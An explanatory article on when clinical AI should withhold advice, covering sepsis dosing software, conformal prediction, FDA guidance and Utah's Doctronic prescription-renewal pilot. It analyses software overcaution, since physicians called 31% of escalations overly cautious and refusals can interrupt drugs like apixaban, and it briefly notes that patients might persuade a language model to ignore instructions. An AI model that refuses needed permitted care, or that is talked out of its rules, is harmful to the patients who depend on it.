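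A single choice between starting and waiting is easier to evaluate from records than a choice among 25 actions every four hours, because more patients' treatment will match the learned strategy by chance. But sicker patients may still receive vasopressin at different times from other patients, for reasons the records omit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because OVISS found a larger reduction in mortality than earlier research suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the drugs may have no effect on mortality.

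A randomised trial called VASSPR is directly testing when to start vasopressin. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting it at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and at 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. (The protocol's abstract says milligrams, evidently meaning micrograms.) The trial does not use AI, and its main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support the general direction of the OVISS result, but hospitals could then adopt the threshold without any software. To show that a learned model adds something, a trial would have to compare the model's advice with a good fixed threshold.

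Prospective evidence on dosing advice is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid management is retrospective and can only suggest hypotheses. It describes decision support as acceptable at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before any unsupervised use.

### What a missing recommendation tells the clinician

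If dosing software gives no recommendation, the default therapy is whatever the clinical team would have chosen without it. This is a better default than most dosing devices have, because the team can examine the patient. But it depends on the team recognising that they must make the decision themselves.

The absence of a sepsis alert can be misleading. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Suppose 70 of 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis. At those rates, the model raises about 193 alerts, 23 of them correct, and 47 of the 807 patients without an alert have sepsis. Their risk is 5.8%, compared with 7% for all patients, so the absence of an alert gives a nurse almost no reason for reassurance.

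Giving no recommendation can also use up the time available for treatment. The same review describes a study of TREWS, another alert system, covering over 590,000 patient encounters. When staff acted on an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. Staff chose which alerts to act on, so differences between the patients may explain part of this gap. Still, a program that works in four-hour steps could take more than three hours to show that it has no recommendation.

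Dosing software can recommend giving no drug, which is different from making no recommendation. If a blank field could mean either, someone might stop norepinephrine for a patient whose blood pressure would then collapse within minutes. When the software defers, the display should show that there is no recommendation, the reason, and when the software last had usable data. The display should also remove old recommendations after a fixed time, much as AndroidAPS blocks outdated suggestions from reaching an insulin pump.

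### Choosing which cases to defer

Selective prediction is the simplest method of deferral. The software calculates a confidence score c(x) for each case x and compares it with a threshold τ:

recommend if c(x) ≥ τ, otherwise defer

Developers describe the result with two numbers:

coverage = cases with a recommendation / all cases

selective error = wrong recommendations / cases with a recommendation

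A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is informative, also lowers the selective error. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and defers the 200 cases with the lowest scores, which contain 60 of the errors. It then makes 40 errors in the remaining 800 cases, so coverage is 80% and the selective error falls from 10% to 5%.

That looks like a large improvement, but the 200 deferred patients still need a decision. The number that matters to patients is

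total errors = errors among the cases kept + deferred cases × clinicians' error rate on those cases

| Arrangement | Software errors | Clinician errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 deferred, clinicians err on 20% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 200 deferred, clinicians err on 35% | 40 | 70 | 110 |

Deferring to clinicians reduces errors only if they err on fewer than 30% of the deferred cases, which is the software's own error rate on those cases. If clinicians err on 35%, deferral does more harm than good, even though the software's own record looks as good as it would with more accurate clinicians. Clinicians' average error rate is not enough to show whether deferral helps, because cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for people. A doctor who errs on 10% of all patients could easily err on 35% of these.

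Learning to defer takes the clinician into account during training. Instead of minimising only the software's errors, it minimises the total above. In the ideal case, the rule becomes

defer case x if P(clinician wrong | x) < P(software wrong | x)

Suppose the 200 deferred cases consist of two groups of 100. The software errs on 30% of each group, while clinicians err on 15% of the first and 55% of the second, an average of 35%. Deferring only the first group leads to 15 clinician errors in that group, 30 software errors in the second, and 40 software errors in the cases outside the 200. The total of 85 errors is lower than if all 200 cases or none were deferred. A rule based only on the software's confidence could not distinguish the two groups.

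To learn such a rule, developers need to know how clinicians would decide and which decisions were right. In sepsis, it is particularly hard to know which decisions were right, since even specialists disagree about the best dose. The learned rule can also become outdated as clinicians' error rates change. Clinicians will probably make more errors than they did in the training data if they receive ten deferred cases at once on a night shift, or if they have lost practice because the software handles the easy cases.

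### What conformal prediction guarantees

A confidence score of 90% does not mean that the software is right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, which one of the insulin monitors used to set its safety margin, replaces the score with a range of outcomes based on past errors. For a vasopressor, it could work like this:

1. The software predicts the mean pressure one hour after a dose for n past patients whose data it did not use in training.
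2. For each patient, the developers calculate the error, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual pressure.
3. They sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses they accept.
4. For a new patient, the software reports the range from prediction − q to prediction + q.

With 99 past patients and α at 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 9 mmHg, a prediction of 76 gives a range from 67 to 85. The whole range is above 65, so the software can recommend the dose. A prediction of 70 gives a range from 61 to 79, and the software defers.

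The guarantee is

P(actual pressure lies within the range) ≥ 1 − α

It holds for any prediction model, even a poor one, as long as the new patient and the past patients are exchangeable. Roughly, this means they come from the same population and their order does not matter.

The standard guarantee is an average over similar cases, so the ranges may be correct less than 90% of the time for some kinds of patient. If they are correct for 95% of 900 ordinary patients but only 45% of 100 patients in severe shock, they are correct for 900 of the 1,000 and meet the target, even though they are wrong for most of the patients in greatest danger.

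The guarantee also does not cover a changed population. If the same software moves to a hospital where half of the patients are in severe shock, and the two error rates stay the same, the ranges are correct only 70% of the time. The display would not show this change, so the hospital would have to compare predictions with actual pressures in its own patients and recalibrate.

In dosing, the past errors come from doses that clinicians chose, so they may not apply to a dose that clinicians would rarely give such a patient. The same gap in the records limits off-policy evaluation. The 90% applies to all patients taken together, not separately to those for whom the software recommends a dose. If it recommends a dose in 300 of 1,000 cases, most of the 100 permitted misses could fall among those 300, so developers need to measure errors in those cases directly.

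### Whether clinicians catch unsafe advice

In an advisory system, the last safeguard against a bad dose is the clinician, who can reject it. Researchers can test this safeguard only with advice that differs from what the clinician would have done anyway. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios, including some where the AI Clinician's recommendations matched the recorded doses of both drugs and others where they matched for only one.

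*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 physical simulation study, gave physicians both safe and unsafe recommendations. The physicians rejected unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones but did not stop all of them. They asked for a more senior opinion more often when the advice was unsafe, and junior physicians asked more often than senior ones. Asking a senior colleague is a useful form of handover, but it works only if one is available.

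The researchers also studied physicians' visual attention in the 2025 simulation, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) did in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but paid no more attention to the accompanying explanations. This suggests that they recognised a strange dose from their own knowledge of the patient. Explanations can do little to help physicians catch errors if an alarming recommendation doesn't prompt them to read the explanation.

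Comments from colleagues persuaded a minority of physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation. A second person at the bedside is therefore not automatically an independent check, especially if both people have seen the same advice. The researchers think a short briefing on the system's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented the physicians from being persuaded, but that remains to be tested.

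In a simulation, physicians know they are being observed and may see several dangerous recommendations in an hour. On a ward, they might see one in several weeks, after hundreds of sensible ones. Familiarity may also weaken physicians' scrutiny, as it may have for the doctors who reviewed the same insulin plans twice. Simulations with unsafe advice at a realistically low rate would be more informative but would need many more sessions.

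How much the software should defer also depends on the share of its errors that clinicians catch. In the earlier example, suppose they catch half of all wrong recommendations and never reject a correct one. Without deferral, 50 of the 100 errors remain. With 200 cases deferred and a 20% error rate among clinicians, 60 errors remain, 20 from the software and 40 from clinicians. Deferral is worse here because, on the difficult cases, a clinician who sees the advice does better than one who decides alone. If clinicians catch only 10% of wrong recommendations, 90 errors remain without deferral and 76 with it. The two totals are equal when clinicians catch a third of wrong recommendations. Software should therefore defer more when its users accept nearly everything, and can offer advice more often when a dependable reviewer checks it.

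### FDA's test of independent review

American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a healthcare professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the software.

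To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the required inputs and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, which data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values

FDA does not ask software to withhold a recommendation when it is uncertain. The last item comes closest, because a clinician who sees that the lactate result is missing can discount the advice. But the clinician must then judge how much the missing value matters, which the software may be better able to estimate.

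Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because FDA considers a professional unlikely to have enough time for a proper review. FDA also warns that automation bias increases under time pressure and can lead people either to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them. A system that defers silently risks causing the second error. FDA supports its claim about urgency with a single conference paper, from 2004, so experiments on current systems would be valuable.

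Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time-critical". FDA's examples give some indication of what the term means. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and offers several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt, while software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device.

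A product like the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device too, because it recommends a specific vasopressor dose for patients in danger and uses repeated vital signs, which FDA may treat as a signal. The manufacturer could still sell it, but would have to meet FDA's device requirements even if a clinician reviewed the recommendations.

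## Language models that renew prescriptions or adjust doses

When the sepsis software gives no recommendation, a clinical team is already treating the patient. But someone who asks a website to renew a prescription may have no doctor available, and their tablets will run out on a predictable day. Refusing the renewal protects them if the drug has become harmful. If they still need it, refusing is safe only until going without the drug starts to harm them.

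In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI software from Doctronic, a New York startup, interviews patients and renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The software uses language models, which are conversational programs trained on large amounts of text. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI to renew prescriptions this way, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

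### Drugs on the list

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to start a drug or change a dose.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers, diabetes tablets and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. It excludes controlled substances. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also excludes drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectables, so the system cannot renew insulin.

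The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) is only partly right in describing the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and doctors normally monitor patients on either drug with blood tests.

The list also gives no strengths, forms or maximum durations. It includes the painkiller ketorolac, for example. The drug's US label limits the tablets to five days of use, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. A doctor or pharmacist would probably catch a request to renew it, but a list that stated a maximum duration would block the request without relying on either.

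### Checks before a renewal

A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a physician.
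4. The software asks about the reason for the drug, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. But if the software can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it declines to help and gives an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label then gets no renewal, for a reason unrelated to the drug, and no clinician knows.

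A dispensing record shows what the patient collected but not a doctor's later instructions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that a hospital may have stopped or replaced a drug while the old prescription still looks active. The patient's full medical record could show this. The office considered requiring patients to either give access to that record or have a free telehealth appointment. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and record their reasons if they decline.

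The office mainly argues that ordinary renewals often rely on no more information. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription using only the dispensing history, and covering doctors often approve refills in batches with little individual review. A strict rule would also exclude patients without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. However, the office concedes that past records matter most for chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. A pharmacist who knows the patient may also notice something that a text conversation misses.

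### Three phases of physician review

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would take much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases are checked in phase 2. That would considerably weaken oversight, because phase 2 is when a wrong renewal can first reach a patient before any doctor has seen it.

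In October 2026 the pilot was still in phase 1, which required a physician to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement's initial 12 months ended around 24 October, and it could be extended once, by up to 12 months. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme.

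Phase 1 is too small to rule out rare serious harm. If none of its 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one patient in 83, by the rule of three. Completing phase 2 without serious harm would lower that limit to about one in 417. The phase 1 result would also depend partly on the doctors' checking, as with the hospital insulin system RL-DITR.

The agreement requires benchmarks for moving between phases but gives no numbers. Utah has since set numbers for a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). To advance, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", cases where the patient does not qualify for the drug.

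The second condition is better because it concerns the errors that matter most, but it needs enough cases. According to HealthDay, Nolla's first phase covers 100 patients. If ten of them have a hard stop and the software catches all ten, its long-run miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 26%. Developers could add simulated patients with known hard stops to get a more useful estimate.

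### What the first five months showed

Utah published results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and called 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

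| | Software would renew | Software escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician would renew | 655 | 87 | 742 |
| Physician would wait | 65 | 193 | 258 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The software therefore escalated 193 of the 258 requests that the physician wanted to hold and would have renewed the other 65, or 25%. That 25% is a better indication than the 91% agreement rate of the risk patients will face once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance.

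A second physician reviewed the 65 renewals that the first had questioned and thought most of them could go ahead. If approval by either physician counts, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate, and about 22 were approved by neither. But no second physician seems to have checked the 655 renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the percentage. Doctronic would fail Nolla's standard on the first physician's judgments alone (91%) but pass if approval by either physician counts (97%).

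According to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, and the risk when they disagreed was generally mild. This is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If the software never asked a patient about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician would see an unremarkable interview and agree. The state has started an independent review. To test the interview itself, a clinician would have to question some of the patients separately, without seeing the software's notes.

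Doctronic supported its application with a comparison of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is a different task, so the five-month results are better evidence despite their small sample.

### Knowing when to abstain

The software defers by escalating cases, and the table shows that its escalations often matched physicians' judgment. Physicians wanted to wait in 69% of the cases it escalated, but in only 9% of those it would have renewed. Some of that gap may come from automation bias if the reviewers saw the software's recommendation first.

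A language model can also attach a confidence to its answer. The confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are correct. Calibration lets developers choose a confidence threshold for each drug, for instance a stricter one for anticoagulants than for antihistamines. Utah's published results contain only the final decision, so they can't show whether Doctronic's system is calibrated.

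A good test of abstention would take cases that a model answers correctly and remove something it needs, such as a kidney result, or make two facts conflict. The model should then escalate. Two error rates matter, and the table gives rough versions of both for the pilot:

- the share of requests that should wait but that the software would renew (65 of 258, or 25%)
- the share of acceptable requests that it escalates (87 of 742, or 12%)

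Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more drugs. Suppose a looser threshold released 60 of the 87 overcautious cases and 15 of the 193 justified ones. More patients would get their tablets without delay, but the software would then miss 80 of the 258 requests that should wait, or 31%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution in a new system is welcome.

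Overcaution is welcome only if the patient still gets an answer in time. In phase 1, an unnecessary escalation makes little difference because a physician reviews every case anyway. In phase 3, it would make a patient wait for a doctor when they could have had the drug within minutes.

### When a refusal interrupts a needed drug

Apixaban, an anticoagulant on the list, shows the difficulty. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, take it to prevent strokes, but it can also cause serious bleeding. Its half-life is about 12 hours, so a patient who runs out has roughly a quarter of the drug left after one day and 6% after two, and loses protection against strokes as the level falls. Its US label warns against stopping early for this reason.

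Delaying a renewal raises the chance of harm if the patient runs out of the drug. Suppose a patient's risk of stroke is 5% a year without the drug and 2% with it. A week's gap then adds about 0.06 percentage points, or six strokes for every 10,000 such gaps. No single refusal to renew looks dangerous, but a system that served hundreds of thousands of patients could cause strokes that nobody would trace back to a delayed renewal.

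Renewing atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, can usually wait. Cholesterol damages arteries over years, so a stable patient loses little by missing a week. Interrupting other drugs on the list can be as dangerous as interrupting apixaban, or more so. Suddenly stopping a beta-blocker such as metoprolol can cause chest pain or a heart attack in someone with coronary disease. Patients who have taken prednisone for months may no longer make enough of their own steroid hormone, so stopping abruptly can be fatal.

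The reason for the escalation matters as much as the drug:

| Situation | Effect of simply refusing | Better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, patient reports black stools | Avoids adding to the bleeding, but the patient may need treatment at once | Urgent contact with a physician or emergency care |
| Apixaban, no symptoms, kidney test overdue | Stroke risk rises within days | Short supply while the patient has the test |
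| Long-term prednisone, missed appointment | Possible adrenal failure | Short supply and an early appointment |
| Records show a newer dose | Avoids the old dose, but the patient may have neither | Same-day check with the prescriber or pharmacy |
| Atorvastatin, possible interaction | Little harm for some days | Wait for the physician |
| Identity does not match | Keeps the drug from the wrong person | A staff member who can verify identity another way |

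Continuing the drug while waiting could be the more dangerous choice in the first row, but in the second it is more dangerous to wait without the drug. Software that treats every escalation as a refusal therefore gets the second case wrong, because it leaves the patient without the drug.

Utah's office cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, another founder of Doctronic, calls these deaths preventable and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. The estimate is weaker evidence of preventable deaths than he suggests, because people who miss their medicines often differ from others in health, income and access to care. Still, it is a good reason to count interrupted supply as a hazard and to measure it.

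### Bridging supplies and unanswered escalations

A bridging supply is a small quantity of the drug that lasts until someone can decide about the full renewal. To avoid a gap,

days of tablets left + days of bridging supply ≥ days until a decision + days to dispense

Suppose a patient on apixaban has two days of tablets left, the blood test and the physician's decision will take six days, and the pharmacy needs one more. The patient will go five days without the drug unless someone provides a bridging supply of at least five days. Like the opioid pump's permission, this supply expires, so the patient cannot go on indefinitely without the test. This limit only works if the system refuses to keep issuing bridging supplies for the same missing test.

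Same-day review is better when the patient has symptoms, because a physician can decide whether to stop the drug, replace it or send the patient to hospital. It requires an available doctor, and a queue can build up, so the system also needs a deadline after which an unanswered case passes to someone else.

In the pilot's first months, the software escalated 280 of every 1,000 requests. If the first physician misses a four-hour deadline for 5% of those, 14 patients are still waiting. If their cases then pass to a second physician who independently misses 5%, fewer than one patient on average is still waiting. But two physicians who share an overloaded inbox on a holiday weekend would miss many of the same cases, so the second should work in a separate team and ideally be alerted by telephone instead of by another message.

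The system also needs a default action for when nobody in the escalation chain responds. If a test is overdue but the patient has no symptoms, the default could be a bridging supply of the drug. If the patient has signs of bleeding, it should be an instruction to seek emergency care, and the patient should receive it at the start of the wait rather than after two missed deadlines.

Doctronic's agreement contains none of these arrangements in full. It promises urgent cases immediate attention from a physician, but it sets no response time, provides no bridging supply and does not state who takes over an unanswered case. The listed checks don't include how many tablets the patient has left, although the software could estimate this from the dispensing record.

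The planned measurements would not reveal the problem either. Doctronic is to report how many requests the software denies and, in phase 3, the time from a request to its transmission to the pharmacy. Patients who never get a renewal have no transmission time, so the average excludes them. A more useful measure would be the share of escalated patients who ran out of a drug that a physician later renewed.

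Outside the pilot, a Utah pharmacist may dispense a bridging supply without the prescriber's permission if the patient is taking the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. This emergency refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. It could protect many of the patients whom Doctronic turns away, if they know to ask for it.

An emergency refill could also undo a correct refusal. If the software refuses to renew a patient's apixaban because of bleeding and escalates the case, the patient may still get another month's supply by asking the pharmacist for an emergency refill. Under the agreement, Doctronic labels its renewals as coming from AI, but it has no duty to tell the pharmacy about a refusal or the reason for it. Sending that message would be an easy improvement.

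### Triggers outside the model

A drug list in ordinary code blocks an excluded drug whatever the patient says, but a patient may be able to persuade a language model to ignore an instruction. This difference became relevant when outside security testers found vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system under hostile use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

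That answer is convincing for controlled substances. It is less so for the other drugs, because a typical user can also mislead the software without meaning to, for example by confusing two medicines. Several simple checks can work without trusting the model's judgement:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drug list | Excluded drugs | Wrong form or duration, unless the list states them |
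| Dose range | A label misread as 250 mg instead of 25 | A wrong dose within the usual range |
| Date of last laboratory test | An overdue test | A recent test with an abnormal result |
| Interaction database | Known conflicts between recorded drugs | A drug that nobody recorded |
| Random physician audit | Errors that recur | Most individual errors |

These checks share some of the model's weaknesses. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with apixaban, but people buy it without a prescription, so it does not appear in dispensing records. If the patient doesn't mention taking it, the model and the interaction database both miss the interaction. Like the insulin monitors, these checks need their own source of information.

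Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation for errors. This can find problems quickly across many cases, but the reviewing model works from the same transcript as the first model and may miss the same kinds of errors. The review should supplement fixed checks.

Laboratory dates became a central part of Utah's response to criticism. In May 2026 the state's policy office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms that can itself cause dangerous ones, and adding rules for several others:

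- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel.** The software asks about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and any positive answer goes to a physician. The first supply lasts 30 days, a physician sees the patient at about day 90 and then twice a year, and current laboratory results must be on file.
- **Prednisone and similar steroids.** The software may not renew short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician sees the patient at day 60 and then every three months.
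- **Chlorthalidone, a diuretic.** The patient needs a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90.

The rules are sensible, but they name individual drugs when the risk is shared by a group of drugs. Ticagrelor also prevents clots and causes bleeding, and it is on the original list but has no matching rule. Furosemide and torsemide are on the list without a matching rule too, although they are diuretics that can disturb the blood's salts much as chlorthalidone does.

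The laboratory rule for anticoagulants can also cause the interruption described above. If the system requires current results before it releases the drug, a patient whose test is two weeks late gets no apixaban. When a test is overdue, the system should shorten the renewal to a bridging supply instead of blocking it, unless the patient has symptoms or known kidney disease.

Utah's slides list changes to the pilot, including clearer processes for certain drugs, better access to records and the removal of one drug, but HealthDay reports that the state removed two drugs.

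A random audit, the main protection in phase 3, catches errors slowly. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and two contain a serious error. If physicians review 10% of the renewals, they have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two errors, and if they review 5%, the chance is about 10%. By the time they see an error, the patient has probably started taking the tablets. Reviewing every anticoagulant and steroid renewal and a smaller share of the antihistamines would find more of the dangerous errors for the same amount of work, though some of the sample would need to stay random to catch problems nobody expected.

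### Objections and liability

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and that patients who renew without one can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, who doubts that software can judge whether a patient's headache or rash comes from the drug.

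The state declined to suspend the pilot. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for phase 1, but it doesn't address the later phases, which were the board's main worry. The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the same gradual reduction in review in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

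The status page, written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. By then Utah had received two monthly reports from the company and had no solid evidence of benefits.

Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Yet the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and for harm from delayed care, and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 per renewal, six monthly renewals cost $24, so the limit for most patients would be $200.

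The clause on delayed care matters most for a system that escalates more than a quarter of its cases, because it would leave the patient to bear any harm from an unanswered escalation. Utah's office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not yet settled whether the company carries the responsibility that a signing doctor normally would.

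### A conversation joined to a fixed insulin protocol

Adjusting a dose through conversation is riskier than renewing a prescription, which leaves the dose unchanged. One way to limit the risk is to have the software talk to the patient while a fixed protocol calculates the dose. A Stanford trial of voice-guided insulin adjustment did this, and its protocol included stopping rules.

An invented protocol for long-acting insulin in type 2 diabetes shows how the parts fit together. The patient reports their glucose each morning before eating, and the protocol applies the first rule that fits:

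1. If any reading is below 54 mg/dL, none has arrived for three days, or the dose has reached 50 units, stop adjusting and call the clinic.
2. If any of the last three readings is below 70, reduce the dose by 4 units.
3. If their average is above 130, increase the dose by 2 units.
4. Otherwise, keep the dose.

If a patient on 20 units has readings of 148, 155 and 162, the average is 155, so the dose rises to 22 units. The software can't raise it to 30, however persuasive the patient is, because it doesn't control the calculation. A doctor can also check all four rules in advance.

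The system can still get a wrong number from the conversation. If the last reading was 62 but the software recorded 162, the protocol raises the dose to 22 units when it should have cut it to 16. Both readings are plausible, so a range check would not catch the error. Reading the value back to the patient would catch many such errors, and receiving it directly from the meter would avoid them.

When the protocol stops adjusting, the patient still needs a dose. After three days without readings, repeating the last dose is a reasonable default for a short time. After a reading of 50, repeating it could cause another low, so a clinician has to set a new dose before the next injection is due. If the clinic doesn't answer by then, a reduced dose the doctor specified in advance is safer than the full dose or none.

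The language model can respond to information that the protocol's four rules don't cover, such as a patient's remark that they have been vomiting since yesterday. It should be able to cancel a dose increase and call the clinic because of such a remark, but not order a larger dose. With this limit, misunderstanding the patient usually causes a delayed increase and an unnecessary call.
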